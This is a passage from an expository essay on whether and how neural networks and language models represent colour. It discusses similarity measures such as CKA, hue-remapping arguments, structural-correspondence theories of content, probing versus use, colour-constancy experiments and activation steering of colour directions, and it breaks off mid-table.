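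For the graded test, they compared every pair of chips. They measured how much the two chips differ in their COLIBRI memberships and how much they differ in an encoder's output, and calculated the rank correlation between the two measurements. A high correlation could simply mean that both follow ordinary colour distance, so they removed its influence with the formula for a partial correlation:

*p* = (*r*ₘₙ − *r*ₘ꜀ *r*ₙ꜀) / √((1 − *r*ₘ꜀²)(1 − *r*ₙ꜀²))

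Here *r*ₘₙ is the encoder's correlation with COLIBRI, *r*ₘ꜀ is the encoder's correlation with colour distance in CIELAB, and *r*ₙ꜀ is COLIBRI's correlation with that distance. Suppose two encoders each have a correlation of 0.6 with COLIBRI, and COLIBRI has a correlation of 0.7 with colour distance. If the first encoder's correlation with colour distance is 0.5, its *p* is 0.40. If the second's is 0.8, its *p* is 0.09, because colour distance accounts for nearly all of that encoder's agreement with COLIBRI.

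On this measure, two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture, scored 0.47 and 0.46 for pictures of shaded spheres, while the best of the other encoders scored 0.28. With flat patches of colour, the lead was smaller, at 0.40 to 0.30. Igali and Shamoi suggest that a network that has to restore pixels keeps more detail about colour. They call the result an association, because the encoders also differ in size, training data and other respects.

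The ranking is nearly the reverse of Akbarinia's. In that study, CLIP came closest to people, and the networks trained to restore images by removing noise were among the worst. In the study by Igali and Shamoi, networks trained to restore images came first, and the two CLIP encoders scored 0.21 and 0.19. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies tested different networks and used different human scales. One scale counts matches with eight colour names, and the other measures degrees of membership after removing the effect of colour distance. A network with the same activations can do well on one scale and badly on the other, so an analyst who calls its colours human-like has to say which scale the comparison uses.

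## Whether similarity structure fixes what a colour feature means

Researchers can compare how a network and a person arrange colours without deciding what any single activation is about. Some philosophers think the arrangement also helps to determine what each activation is about. In the simplest version of this view, a state means red because of its place among other colour states, near the one for orange, further from the one for yellow and furthest from the one for cyan.

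A match between two such arrangements is a structural correspondence, which pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells, rat brain cells that are each most active when the animal is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together, so their activity mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings, even though being active together and being near each other are different kinds of relation. In a network, closeness in activation space could mirror similarity in hue.

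This idea would avoid some difficulties of theories based on causes or training. The lucky network, whose random weights happen to match those of the trained fruit sorter, arranges its activations in the same way, so its states would have the same content. That content would also be observer-independent, because the arrangement exists whether or not anyone examines it, although an analyst describing it still has to choose how to measure distance between activations.

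### Comparing two similarity matrices

To describe an arrangement, an analyst runs pictures through a network and calculates how similar the activations are for each pair. The results form a table, called a similarity matrix or kernel, with one row and one column for each picture. Two networks with different numbers of units produce matrices of the same size for the same pictures, so the analyst can compare them entry by entry. People's ratings of how alike two colours look can also form a similarity matrix.

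The simplest comparison is a correlation between the entries of the two matrices. Another common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The analyst first centres each matrix by subtracting from every entry the averages of its row and column, then adding the average of the whole matrix. For centred matrices *K* and *L*,

CKA(*K*, *L*) = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

where each sum covers all the entries. The score is 1 if one matrix is a scaled copy of the other.

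Suppose one network represents red, yellow, green and blue as the corners of a square, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A second network has only one unit, with an activation of 1 for red and yellow and −1 for green and blue. The similarity of two colours is the dot product of their coordinates.

| Pairs | First network | Second network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each colour with itself | 1 | 1 |
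| Red and yellow, green and blue | 0 | 1 |
| Yellow and green, blue and red | 0 | −1 |
| Red and green, yellow and blue | −1 | −1 |

Each row stands for four entries, because a matrix lists every pair in both orders. Both matrices are already centred. The products add up to 8, and the squares add up to 8 and 16, so the score is 8/√128, or 0.71. That is fairly high, given that the second network doesn't distinguish red from yellow.

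Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, point out that rotating all the points in activation space or enlarging every distance by the same factor doesn't change CKA. The score therefore doesn't depend on which units or directions carry the colours, so a high score doesn't identify a feature for red. To use CKA, the analyst must also know which rows belong together. The first row of both matrices stands for red because a red picture caused the activations, not because of the similarity structure.

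### Turning the hue circle

A symmetrical similarity structure does not by itself determine what its states mean. Suppose a layer encodes six hues at equal steps around a circle: red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120, cyan at 180, blue at 240 and magenta at 300. Red is 60 degrees from two hues, 120 from two others and 180 from the last. Every other hue has the same set of distances.

If an interpreter turns the circle by 60 degrees, so that the state for red now stands for yellow, the state for yellow for green, and so on, every distance stays the same. Six rotations, including the one that moves nothing, and six reflections preserve the distances. The structure therefore fits twelve assignments of hues to states equally well, and doesn't determine that the state at 0 degrees means red. The argument resembles the old puzzle of whether one person might see red where another sees green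 without either finding out.

Uneven spacing can remove the symmetry. For example, moving yellow by 10 degrees, to 50 degrees, rules out all eleven alternative re-mappings. Red and yellow become the only pair 50 degrees apart, and yellow and green become the only pair 70 degrees apart. Any re-mapping that keeps the distances must map each pair to itself, and yellow is the only hue in both, so it stays where it is. Red and green must then stay too, and their distances from the other three hues fix those as well.

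An analyst needs accurate measurements to benefit from this. Suppose the interpreter swaps red with yellow, green with magenta, and cyan with blue.

| Pair | Distance | Pair after the swap | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red and yellow | 50 | Yellow and red | 50 |
| Yellow and green | 70 | Red and magenta | 60 |
| Red and green | 120 | Yellow and magenta | 110 |
| Red and cyan | 180 | Yellow and blue | 170 |

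The swap changes each distance by at most 10 degrees, so measurement errors of that size could hide the difference between the correct assignment and a wrong one.

Real networks do space hues unevenly. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, studied three models that answer questions about images: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. For each of 100 hues, they averaged the activations for images containing it and subtracted the average for all images, which gave one direction per hue. The directions formed a closed loop, with the greens crowded together. Similarity fell as hues moved up to about 90 degrees apart, then rose again in places. Because the crowding makes one part of the loop different from the rest, turning the loop so that each hue takes another's place would change the distances between hues.

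Savietto and colleagues at one point attribute the crowding to the language model inside each system, which works with separate words or pieces of words, but their conclusion leaves open whether it comes from language or something else. The choice of hues may also contribute. Savietto and colleagues took equal steps around the HSV circle, as did de Vries and colleagues, whose wide green category may partly reflect that choice.

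### Matching colours without labels

If the structure of human colour judgements has no close symmetries, a program should be able to match two sets of judgements using only the distances between colours. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) tested this with 93 colours in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who rated how different two colours looked on a scale from 0 to 7. They also asked the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the pairs, describing each colour by its hex code, which gives its red, green and blue values.

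The matching program receives two tables of differences, *D* and *D*′, with no labels. It looks for weights Γ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Γᵢₖ is large if colour *i* in the first table corresponds to colour *k* in the second. The sum is small if pairs of corresponding colours are about equally far apart in both tables. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times with different settings and starting points and kept the solution with the lowest sum. They used the labels only afterwards, to count how many colours the program had matched with themselves. Random matching would get about 1 per cent right.

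| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours correctly matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5.4% |

CIELAB correlates better with people's judgements than GPT-3.5 does, yet the program matched fewer of CIELAB's colours. Two structures can correlate highly because they have similar large differences, such as those between reds and greens, even if their small differences, such as those between two reds, don't correspond.

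The GPT-4 result is evidence against the re-mapping argument as applied to the whole range of colours people see. The program had no labels, and its best solution put nearly all the colours in the right place, so the two structures must be both similar and uneven. *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method can also align the colour structures of people with typical colour vision. When the 2023 study compared such people with the colour-blind group, only 7.5 per cent of the colours matched.

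Kawakita and colleagues averaged the ratings within each group in their 2023 study, which may hide differences between individuals. GPT-4's ratings are outputs, so they don't show how its activations are arranged. The model may also have learned how people compare colours from the human-written text it was trained on. A version of GPT-4 that saw coloured patches gave a similar result, with slightly fewer matches, but it could have drawn on the same text. Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compare people with deep neural networks more directly in a 2025 preprint that Igali and Shamoi cite.

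### Structure without a subject

Even a structure with no symmetries does not determine whether its states are about colours at all. With yellow moved to 50 degrees, the six states correspond to the six hues in only one way, but they also correspond to six positions of a clock's hour hand, which moves 30 degrees every hour. The hand points in the same six directions at 12:00, 1:40, 4:00, 6:00, 8:00 and 10:00. The matching program would pair the states with these times just as well as with the hues.

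The mathematician Max Newman made the general objection in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that if we knew only the structure, we would know little more than how many things there are. Any collection with enough members has relations with the required structure, because a relation can be an arbitrary list of pairs. Six coins could have the same structure as the hues, since someone could assign each pair of coins the distance between the corresponding pair of hues.

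A defender of structure could allow only natural relations. This would exclude the arbitrary list for the coins but not the positions of the hour hand, because the angles between those positions are as natural as differences in hue. Even if the defender could exclude clocks, the hues of pixels and paint would still have much the same structure in daylight.

### Whether the network uses the correspondence

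Williams accepts that structural correspondences are too common to give a state content on their own. He argues that the system must also exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions.

The first is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing has to respond to the relations among the internal states. In an example Williams borrows from Shea, neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and these differences happen to match some relation among things in the person's surroundings. The neurons' colours don't represent that relation, because nothing in the brain responds to those colours.

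The second condition is that the correspondence must help explain why the system succeeds at its task. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog's brain might respond to the distances between its own states. But the match with the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

This answers the example of the clock. Suppose the fruit sorter uses positions on its hue circle to decide which fruit is ripe. If people redesigned clocks so that the hour hand moved unevenly, the circle would no longer correspond to times, but the machine would sort as well as before. It would make mistakes, however, if someone rearranged the circle so that it no longer matched the hues of the fruit.

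But the reply relies on more than structure. Following Shea, Williams defines success by what evolution, learning or survival has stabilised. The lucky network then has no tasks to succeed at until it has some history, so the theory loses one of its attractions. It also faces the choice between pixels and paint, because in daylight the fruit sorter's circle matches both the hues of the pixels and the hues of the fruit's skins.

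Williams proposes deciding between two such candidates by changing the network's internal arrangement so that it fits one better and the other worse, then measuring the effect on performance. The test only works if the two candidates differ somewhere, so the fruit sorter's test would have to include fruit under coloured lamps, where the pixels and the skins no longer have the same hues.

Savietto and colleagues provide some evidence about the first condition. They showed the three models an image with 4 to 12 coloured squares, each labelled with a letter, and asked which square was closest to another colour. They measured a model's confidence by how far the score of its chosen letter exceeded the average score of the others. Confidence depended on whether the chosen colour stood out as the most similar one. The correlation with confidence was between 0.78 and 0.84 when they measured similarity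 between the models' own colour directions, but only between 0.60 and 0.66 when they used distance on the HSV circle.

The internal distances were much less useful for predicting which letter a model would choose. They were right 70 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 to 72 per cent for HSV distance, though HSV distance did slightly better than the internal distances for InternVL2.5.

A search task gave similar results. A model asked whether an image contained, for example, a purple heart made more mistakes when another object in the image had a direction close to that of a purple heart. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the heart was there, and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it wasn't. These figures come from grouped trials, and grouping usually makes correlations stronger.

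The results suggest that later processing responds to distances between colour states, but they are correlations. Savietto and colleagues also replaced one colour direction with another, which changed the colours that models reported. This shows that later processing is sensitive to the directions themselves, whereas Williams's condition concerns the relations between them.

### Colour in models that learn from text

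The distinction between having a correspondence and exploiting it matters most for language models, because many of them never receive an image. Research on the geometry of colour in these models goes back to a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues. As Williams describes it, they gave three models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive, and compared the arrangement of the activations with the positions of the same colours in CIELAB. Using two methods of analysis, they found a modest but statistically significant correspondence.

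Williams doesn't think this shows that the models represent relations between colours. Words for similar colours may tend to occur in similar contexts. If so, the way people use colour words has some of the structure of colour itself. A model could then exploit the correspondence between its activations and the use of words, and the match with CIELAB would be a side effect.

Which correspondence a model exploits may depend on how engineers trained it. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model trained only to predict text still succeeds if it answers "Warsaw", because people keep writing that. In later training, many developers also reward models for answers that people judge truthful and helpful. A model trained this way fails when it answers "Warsaw", and Williams sees this as another reason to expect structures that correspond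 to the world. Similarly, rewarding correct descriptions of colour could favour a structure that matches colours over one that matches only the use of colour words. But the people who give the rewards can be wrong, as the labellers were about the red van.

Loyola and colleagues made the comparison with CIELAB in five models trained on text and one that also processes images. They used people's descriptions of colours, some plain, such as "dark green", and some figurative, such as "garden's darkest night". For each layer, they calculated the CKA between the model's arrangement of the descriptions and the arrangement of the described colours in CIELAB. Most scores were between 0.0 and 0.2. They were highest in early layers and fell by about 80 per cent by the last layer.

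The five text models' highest scores were between 0.31 and 0.41 for English descriptions that contained a basic colour term, but between 0.07 and 0.10 for those that didn't. Loyola and colleagues also compared descriptions of the same colours in different languages. The CKA between the languages' arrangements was between 0.56 and 0.71 at the start of the models and fell to between 0.29 and 0.56 by the last layer. They conclude that text gives models a geometry of colour language that is partly shared across languages, but not a geometry of colour perception.

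Yet the same study reports 96.7 per cent accuracy in classifying colours as warm or cool, a task where guessing would be right about half the time. This was the best result for one model, Mistral-7B. Loyola and colleagues obtained it by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations in one layer.

The two figures are compatible, as in the studies by de Vries and Nadler and their colleagues, because a probe can pick out the useful directions while CKA counts them all. If a layer varies equally along 100 independent directions and only one of them separates warm colours from cool ones, a probe can sort the colours perfectly. But the CKA between the whole layer and a scale that records only warm and cool is 1/√100, or 0.1, if calculated with the simple similarities from the example of the square. The probe's accuracy is also weak evidence about perception, because many of the descriptions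 name a colour and a probe can classify "dark green" as cool by recognising the word "green".

Loyola and colleagues argue that layers that match CIELAB better also do better at colour tasks, and report a correlation of 0.70 for one model on one set of descriptions. Of all 120 such correlations, 15 (12.5 per cent) were statistically significant, and about 6 would be significant by chance at the usual threshold of 5 per cent. The relationship may be real, but reporting 0.70 alone makes it look stronger than it is.

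CIELAB is also an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Kawakita and colleagues' matching program could align hardly any CIELAB colours with people's ratings, despite the correlation of 0.71. A weak match with CIELAB therefore doesn't necessarily mean a weak match with people. Still, the wide gap between descriptions with and without colour terms suggests that the models' geometry depends heavily on words.

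### Agreement between networks

If many different networks arrange colours in the same way, the arrangement is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. Savietto and colleagues found correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 among the three models' similarity matrices for their 100 hues. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their evidence is that similarity scores between networks rise with capability.

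*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that network size alone can raise these scores. When the number of test items is limited, even unrelated activations have some CKA similarity by chance, and this chance similarity grows with the ratio of units to items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match tends to be higher even if the networks have nothing in common.

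To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing between the two networks' items many times and recalculate the score each time. They set a threshold *t* that chance scores exceed about 5 per cent of the time. A raw score *s* above *t* becomes (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), and any other score becomes 0. If two networks have a raw score of 0.5 and *t* is 0.1, the corrected score is 0.44. For wider networks with a *t* of 0.4, the same raw score becomes 0.17. When researchers report the score for the best-matching pair of layers, Gröger and colleagues also use the best pair's score in each shuffle.

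Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores did not rise systematically with model size. Another measure is the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are. They think this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

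The study didn't test colours in particular, but its conclusion matters for the re-mapping argument. In the example of six hues, moving yellow to 50 degrees removes the symmetry of the distances but doesn't change any hue's two nearest neighbours, so all twelve re-mappings still preserve those neighbour relations. If networks shared only neighbour relations, that could be too little to distinguish red from yellow. Neighbour relations might preserve more of the structure in a larger set of hues, because crowding among the greens can affect which hues are among the ten nearest.

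Landau and Keren argue that even perfect agreement wouldn't fix what the networks represent, because it is only a correlation. They think researchers would also have to determine which states carry content, how the rest of the system uses them, and how they contribute to success and failure. They accept that networks may share useful structures, and object only to the claim that agreement shows networks are converging on reality itself.

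Landau and Keren also cite the correction by Gröger and colleagues as a practical consequence of the disjunction problem. This overstates the connection, because the correction removes similarity that two networks could have by chance, while the disjunction problem remains even when the similarity is genuine. The similarity structures of two networks might match exactly for every hue, and it would still be unclear whether the networks' states are about pixels or paint.

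Networks may also agree about colour because the images they learn from reflect human vision. Image files group lights roughly as an average human eye does, so networks trained on them will agree about surfaces A and B whenever both have the same values in the files. The three models that Savietto and colleagues tested all process ordinary images and contain language models trained on human text, so their agreement could come from human vision, human language or both.

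None of this implies that the shared arrangement needs an interpreter, and neither did CLIP's training on human captions. If the arrangement differed between networks, that wouldn't imply dependence on interpreters either, because each network's content could come from its own task.

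## Testing which colour property a network uses

The probe that sorted warm from cool colours showed that Mistral-7B's activations contain the distinction, but the model may not use it. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to see how its answers change when they show it specially chosen pictures or alter its activations directly.

### Information that a network doesn't use

Suppose a layer in an image network has two units. The activation of one, *p*, tracks the redness of an object's paint, and the activation of the other, *q*, tracks the redness of the lamp lighting it. The rest of the network computes only a score for "fire engine", 2*p* + 0*q*. A probe that reads *q* can tell red lamps from white ones perfectly, but changing *q* from 0 to 9 doesn't change the score, because the network doesn't use the layer's information about the lamp.

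Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four aspects of representation that are easy to confuse. A state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, the system may be able to read its format, and the system may actually use it. In the example, *q* carries information in a very readable format, and the information might be useful, but the network doesn't use it. Conversely, the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, and the brain uses it, although a simple linear probe couldn't extract it.

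Some researchers call any state that carries information a representation, while others also require that the information be in a usable format or actually be used. Baker and colleagues don't rank these usages, because each suits different research, but they point out that under the loosest one a representation can never be wrong. This is the disjunction problem again, and researchers can avoid it by assuming that the state has a task. If a brain area's task is to find people, for example, its response to an electrical outlet that looks like a face is a mistake.

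Whether the network uses *q* depends less on the analyst, because the analyst doesn't decide whether *q* affects the score. But use alone doesn't settle what a feature represents. Both sides in the dispute about the frog accept that the frog uses the state, and they still disagree about what the state represents.

Baker and colleagues also allow for users outside the system. An engineer could record the electrical activity of someone's brain and use it as a password, ignoring what it does in the brain. A researcher who reads *q* with a probe is also an outside user, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network uses *q* as information about the lamp.

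### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the difference between carrying and using information into tests. On her proposal, a network's activations represent a property if they meet three conditions:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses this information to perform a task.
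3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A probe can test for information. If *Z* is whether a picture shows red paint and *h* is the layer's activations, the information they share is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the paint beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains once the activations are known. If half the pictures show red paint, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a loss of 0.2 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about red paint.

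To test whether the network uses the information a probe detects, the analyst changes the activations to make the probe less certain, for example by lowering its estimate that the colour is red from 95 to 50 per cent. If the network's output gets worse, the network was using that information. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activations, so Harding requires the change to reduce the certainty of every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. She leaves open how to identify these probes.

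The change must also leave information about other properties intact. In Harding's example, the language model BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children … at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". An analyst removes the information about which nouns are singular, and the preference disappears. But if the change also scrambled the model's information about the sentence's structure, losing the preference doesn't show that the model was using the information about which nouns are singular.

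The test for misrepresentation works in the opposite direction. If a network classifies the white wall under the red lamp as a fire engine, the analyst shifts the activations until the probes correctly indicate no red paint, again leaving everything else unchanged. If the classification improves, the original activations misrepresented the paint.

The requirement to change nothing else is hard to meet for the red unit. If one activation carries the information about both paint and pixels, lowering it changes both probes' readings, and the analyst can't tell which property the network was using. These tests can separate the two properties only if the layer represents them at least partly differently.

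*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but drops the misrepresentation condition, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. Dropping it may be reasonable for deciding whether a state represents anything, but it is less helpful for deciding what the state represents, because representing *reddish pixel values* and representing *red surfaces* differ in which responses count as errors.

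### Four pictures that separate the candidates

Four unusual pictures can distinguish between the four candidate contents, which ordinary photographs seldom do. The table gives the activation to expect from a unit that responds accurately to each content.

| If the unit is about | Red ball in white light | Grey card in red light | The word "red" in blue ink | Strawberry painted grey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
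| Reddish pixel values | High | High | Low | Low |
| Red surfaces | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Typically red objects | Low | Low | Low | High |
| The word "red" | Low | Low | High | Low |

A unit for typically red objects should stay inactive for the ball, because balls come in many colours. No two rows are the same, so the analyst can use the four pictures to tell four accurate units apart. However, a unit that represents red surfaces but responds wrongly because of the lamp would have the same activations as a unit that represents reddish pixels. The pictures show what a unit responds to, but the analyst still needs a theory of content to say whether a response is an error.

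The picture of the card also has to include its surroundings. Suppose the card reflects half the light of every colour, and the lamp gives 1 unit of red light but only 0.4 each of green and blue. The card then sends out 0.5 units of red light and 0.2 each of green and blue. A red card that reflects 50 per cent of red light and 20 per cent of green and blue sends out the same light under a white lamp that gives 1 unit of each colour. If the card filled the picture, no network could distinguish the two cases.

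Another difficulty is that a network may process unusual pictures differently from ordinary ones. Baker and colleagues discuss frogs that snap at cardboard shapes moving like worms. This behaviour suggests that frogs detect prey by shape and movement, but the inference fails if frogs process cardboard differently from worms. A network may likewise process a grey strawberry differently from a red one, so an analyst should check that it still recognises the grey one as a strawberry.

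### Words and missing colour in CLIP

CLIP's results on coloured words match the third picture. On a white background, it usually chose the colour the word named over the colour of the ink. When Arias and colleagues added a coloured background, it chose the named colour for 59.5 per cent of the images, the background colour for 38.0 per cent and the ink colour for only 2.4 per cent. These figures are for a text about the colour of the lettering. A text that mentioned the background's colour instead gave almost the same figures, so CLIP's choice depended little on which colour the text referred to.

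Arias and colleagues compare a single unit's activation on coloured patches with its activation on grey copies, and use the difference to calculate a colour selectivity index. The index is high when the activation drops a lot. Turning a strawberry patch grey is much like painting the strawberry grey, so a unit for typically red objects should keep most of its activation and get a low score, while a unit for visible red should get a high one. The index can't distinguish a unit that responds to red pixels from one that responds to red surfaces, because turning the patch grey removes the evidence of both.

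A second index measures whether a unit prefers a particular colour label. It is the share of the unit's total activation across its top images that comes from images with that label. If the top four images have activations of 10, 9, 8 and 3, and only the first three have red ink, the index for red ink is 27/30, or 0.9. Arias and colleagues calculate the index separately for a colour as word, ink and background. They found units with a high index in all three forms in shallower layers than they expected, while units for a single colour word became more common in deeper layers.

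These indices describe activations, so they are evidence of what information the network contains, but not of whether the network uses it. The word test shows that writing affects CLIP's answers, but not which units are responsible. To find out, someone would have to lower the activations of the units for colour words and see whether CLIP then chose the ink colour more often.

The grey card and the grey strawberry are also hard to use for testing CLIP in particular. When a black, white or grey shape lay on a coloured background and the text was about the object's colour, CLIP's answer was the background's colour for 99.8 per cent of the images and the shape's for 0.2 per cent. If CLIP labelled a grey strawberry on a green cloth as green, the label could simply reflect the cloth, so it would be no evidence about typical colours. A neutral background or a strongly coloured strawberry avoids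 the problem.

### Objects in the wrong colour

For *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), researchers recoloured pictures of everyday objects. They asked a model that handles images and text what colour each object is, then picked the new colour at random from the model's five least likely answers. They avoided colours similar to the original, such as orange for red.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 of these pictures, including a blue strawberry, and asks models what colour each object is in the picture and what colour it usually is. The analysis keeps only the cases in which a model answers both questions correctly, "blue" and then "red" for the strawberry, so the results can't show how often typical colour misleads a model. The cases are still useful for testing a feature, because the picture is the same for both questions. If a feature in the language part becomes active only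 when the question is about the usual colour, it is a better candidate for *typically red object* than for visible red.

An object's usual colour may also influence a model's answer without determining it. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) fills an object's outline with a colour in thirteen steps, from 0 to 100 per cent, to find the point at which a model names that colour. The test uses objects in their usual colour, objects in an unusual colour, and shapes with no usual colour. If a model called an apple red at 40 per cent coverage but blue only at 70, its answer would depend partly on what apples usually look like.

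### Networks that discount the lamp

The grey card in red light is a test of colour constancy. In *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network could learn it. They generated pictures of objects floating in a simple room. Each object had the reflectance of one of 1,600 Munsell chips, and the network had to identify the chip. They trained ten copies of a small network under 279 kinds of natural light and another ten under a single daylight, using simulated cone responses as input instead of ordinary pixel values.

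Varying the light forces the network to account for it, because a network that ignored the light would often choose the wrong chip. The lights often shifted an object's colour by more than the distance between neighbouring chips, according to *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* (Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the study.

The researchers scored constancy as

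1 − (distance between the chosen and the correct colour) / (shift caused by the light)

If the light shifts a colour by 10 units in CIELAB and the network's choice is 2 units off, the score is 0.8. A choice that is 10 units off scores 0, and a larger error gives a negative score.

In a test with four new lights, the networks trained under varied light had a median accuracy of 80 per cent across chips and a median constancy score of 1. The networks trained under one daylight had a median accuracy of 0, and most of their constancy scores were negative. The toy unit likewise learned to discount the red lamp only when its training included one. The networks trained under varied light did better under the yellow and blue lights, which resemble natural daylight, than under the green and red ones. Their mean constancy score was 0.96 under the yellow light and 0.82 under the red.

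Flachot and colleagues then changed the scene to see which cues the varied networks used.

| Scene | Result for networks trained under varied light |
| --- | --- |
| Unchanged | Median accuracy 80%, median constancy 1 |
| Without six coloured patches on the back wall | Median accuracy 40%, median constancy 0.62 |
| Object under one light, room under another | Median accuracy 0, median constancy below 0 |
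| Object on a black background | Accuracy about as low as for the networks trained under one daylight |

When the object and the room had different lights, the networks' errors grew with the difference between the lights. The networks evidently used the room to correct for the light on the object, but copies with the same training didn't all rely on the same parts of the room. Hiding the red patch on the wall lowered one copy's accuracy by 22 per cent and another's by only 2.3 per cent. This difference comes from the networks themselves, not from an analyst's method.

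Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026) later compared a network directly with people in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*. They used a virtual reality experiment in which 20 people memorised a grey lizard in neutral light, then had to find it among five lizards under a coloured light. One of the five had the same surface as the original, and another sent the eye the same light that the original had sent in neutral light. Choosing the first counted as 100 per cent constancy and choosing the second as 0, so the task separates surface from light much as the grey card does.

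The network in this study estimates a surface colour for every pixel, and the researchers used its estimates to choose a lizard. People and the network both showed high colour constancy in the normal scenes, and both did worse when the colour directly around the lizard, or the average colour of the scene, no longer provided information about the light. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues had trained the last part of the network on the normal scenes, so its high constancy there is less surprising than the fact that its performance declined as people's did when cues were missing.

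*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) suggests that tests of constancy can reveal whether a model understands an object's own colour or only relies on patterns in its training data. This contrast is too sharp, because the networks in both constancy studies used patterns in their training data to learn to discount the light. These networks also had correct surface colours as training targets, so their success shows that a network can learn colour constancy, but not that an ordinary image classifier does.

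Colour constancy does not require a human-like arrangement of colours. Flachot and colleagues found that their simplest network represented surfaces along dimensions like those of human colour vision, while other designs performed well with a more complex arrangement.

### Orange and brown

Orange and brown need a separate test because they can have the same hue and differ only in relative luminance, which is how much light a patch gives off compared with its surroundings. The same patch can look orange on a black background and brown on a bright white one.

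Suppose a patch has red, green and blue values of (0.5, 0.25, 0) in two pictures, one with a white background and one with a black background. A unit that represents those pixel values should respond equally to both pictures. A unit that represents brown surfaces should respond more to the picture with the white background, where the patch is probably a dark surface in good light. On the black background, the patch could equally be an orange surface in dim light.

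Arias and colleagues included orange and brown among their colour names but gave each name fixed pixel values, so a unit could respond differently to the two without comparing either colour with its surroundings. The hue circle leaves out lightness, so it can't represent the difference between them. An analyst who looked only at hue might therefore report one category where the network separates two.

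### Steering a colour

Specially chosen pictures show what changes a network's activations and answers. Steering changes the activations themselves while the picture stays the same. Savietto and colleagues used it to make their three models report one colour as another. In these models, an image encoder turns a picture into 256 points in activation space, and a language model processes them together with the question. To replace colour *A* with colour *B*, the researchers changed every point *h* to

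*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*ᴬ)*v*ᴬ + (*h* · *v*ᴬ)*v*ᴮ

Here *v*ᴬ and *v*ᴮ are directions of length 1 for the two colours, and *h* · *v*ᴬ is the reading of the point along *v*ᴬ. The formula removes this amount of *A* and adds the same amount of *B*.

If red is the direction (1, 0), blue is (0, 1) and the point is (3, 1), the reading along red is 3. Removing it leaves (0, 1), and adding 3 along blue gives (0, 4). A point with no reading along red does not move. The picture therefore determines the strength of the change, whereas in many other steering methods the analyst chooses it.

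When two colours have overlapping directions, the formula doesn't completely remove the original colour. If orange is (0.8, 0.6), steering the same point from red to orange gives (2.4, 2.8), which still has a reading of 2.4 along red.

Savietto and colleagues compared three ways of finding the directions. A centroid vector is a colour's average minus the overall average, which is also how they found the directions for their 100 hues. A probe vector comes from a classifier trained to detect whether a picture contains the colour. The third method keeps only the parts of the probe vectors that fit a model in which colour and shape are coded separately. All the directions came from computer-generated pictures of shapes, in which each colour had one fixed pixel value.

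The test used 60 photographs, ten for each of red, green, blue, yellow, orange and purple. Steering each photograph towards each of the other five colours gave 300 trials per model and method. A trial succeeded if the model named the new colour instead of the original one.

| Vectors | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
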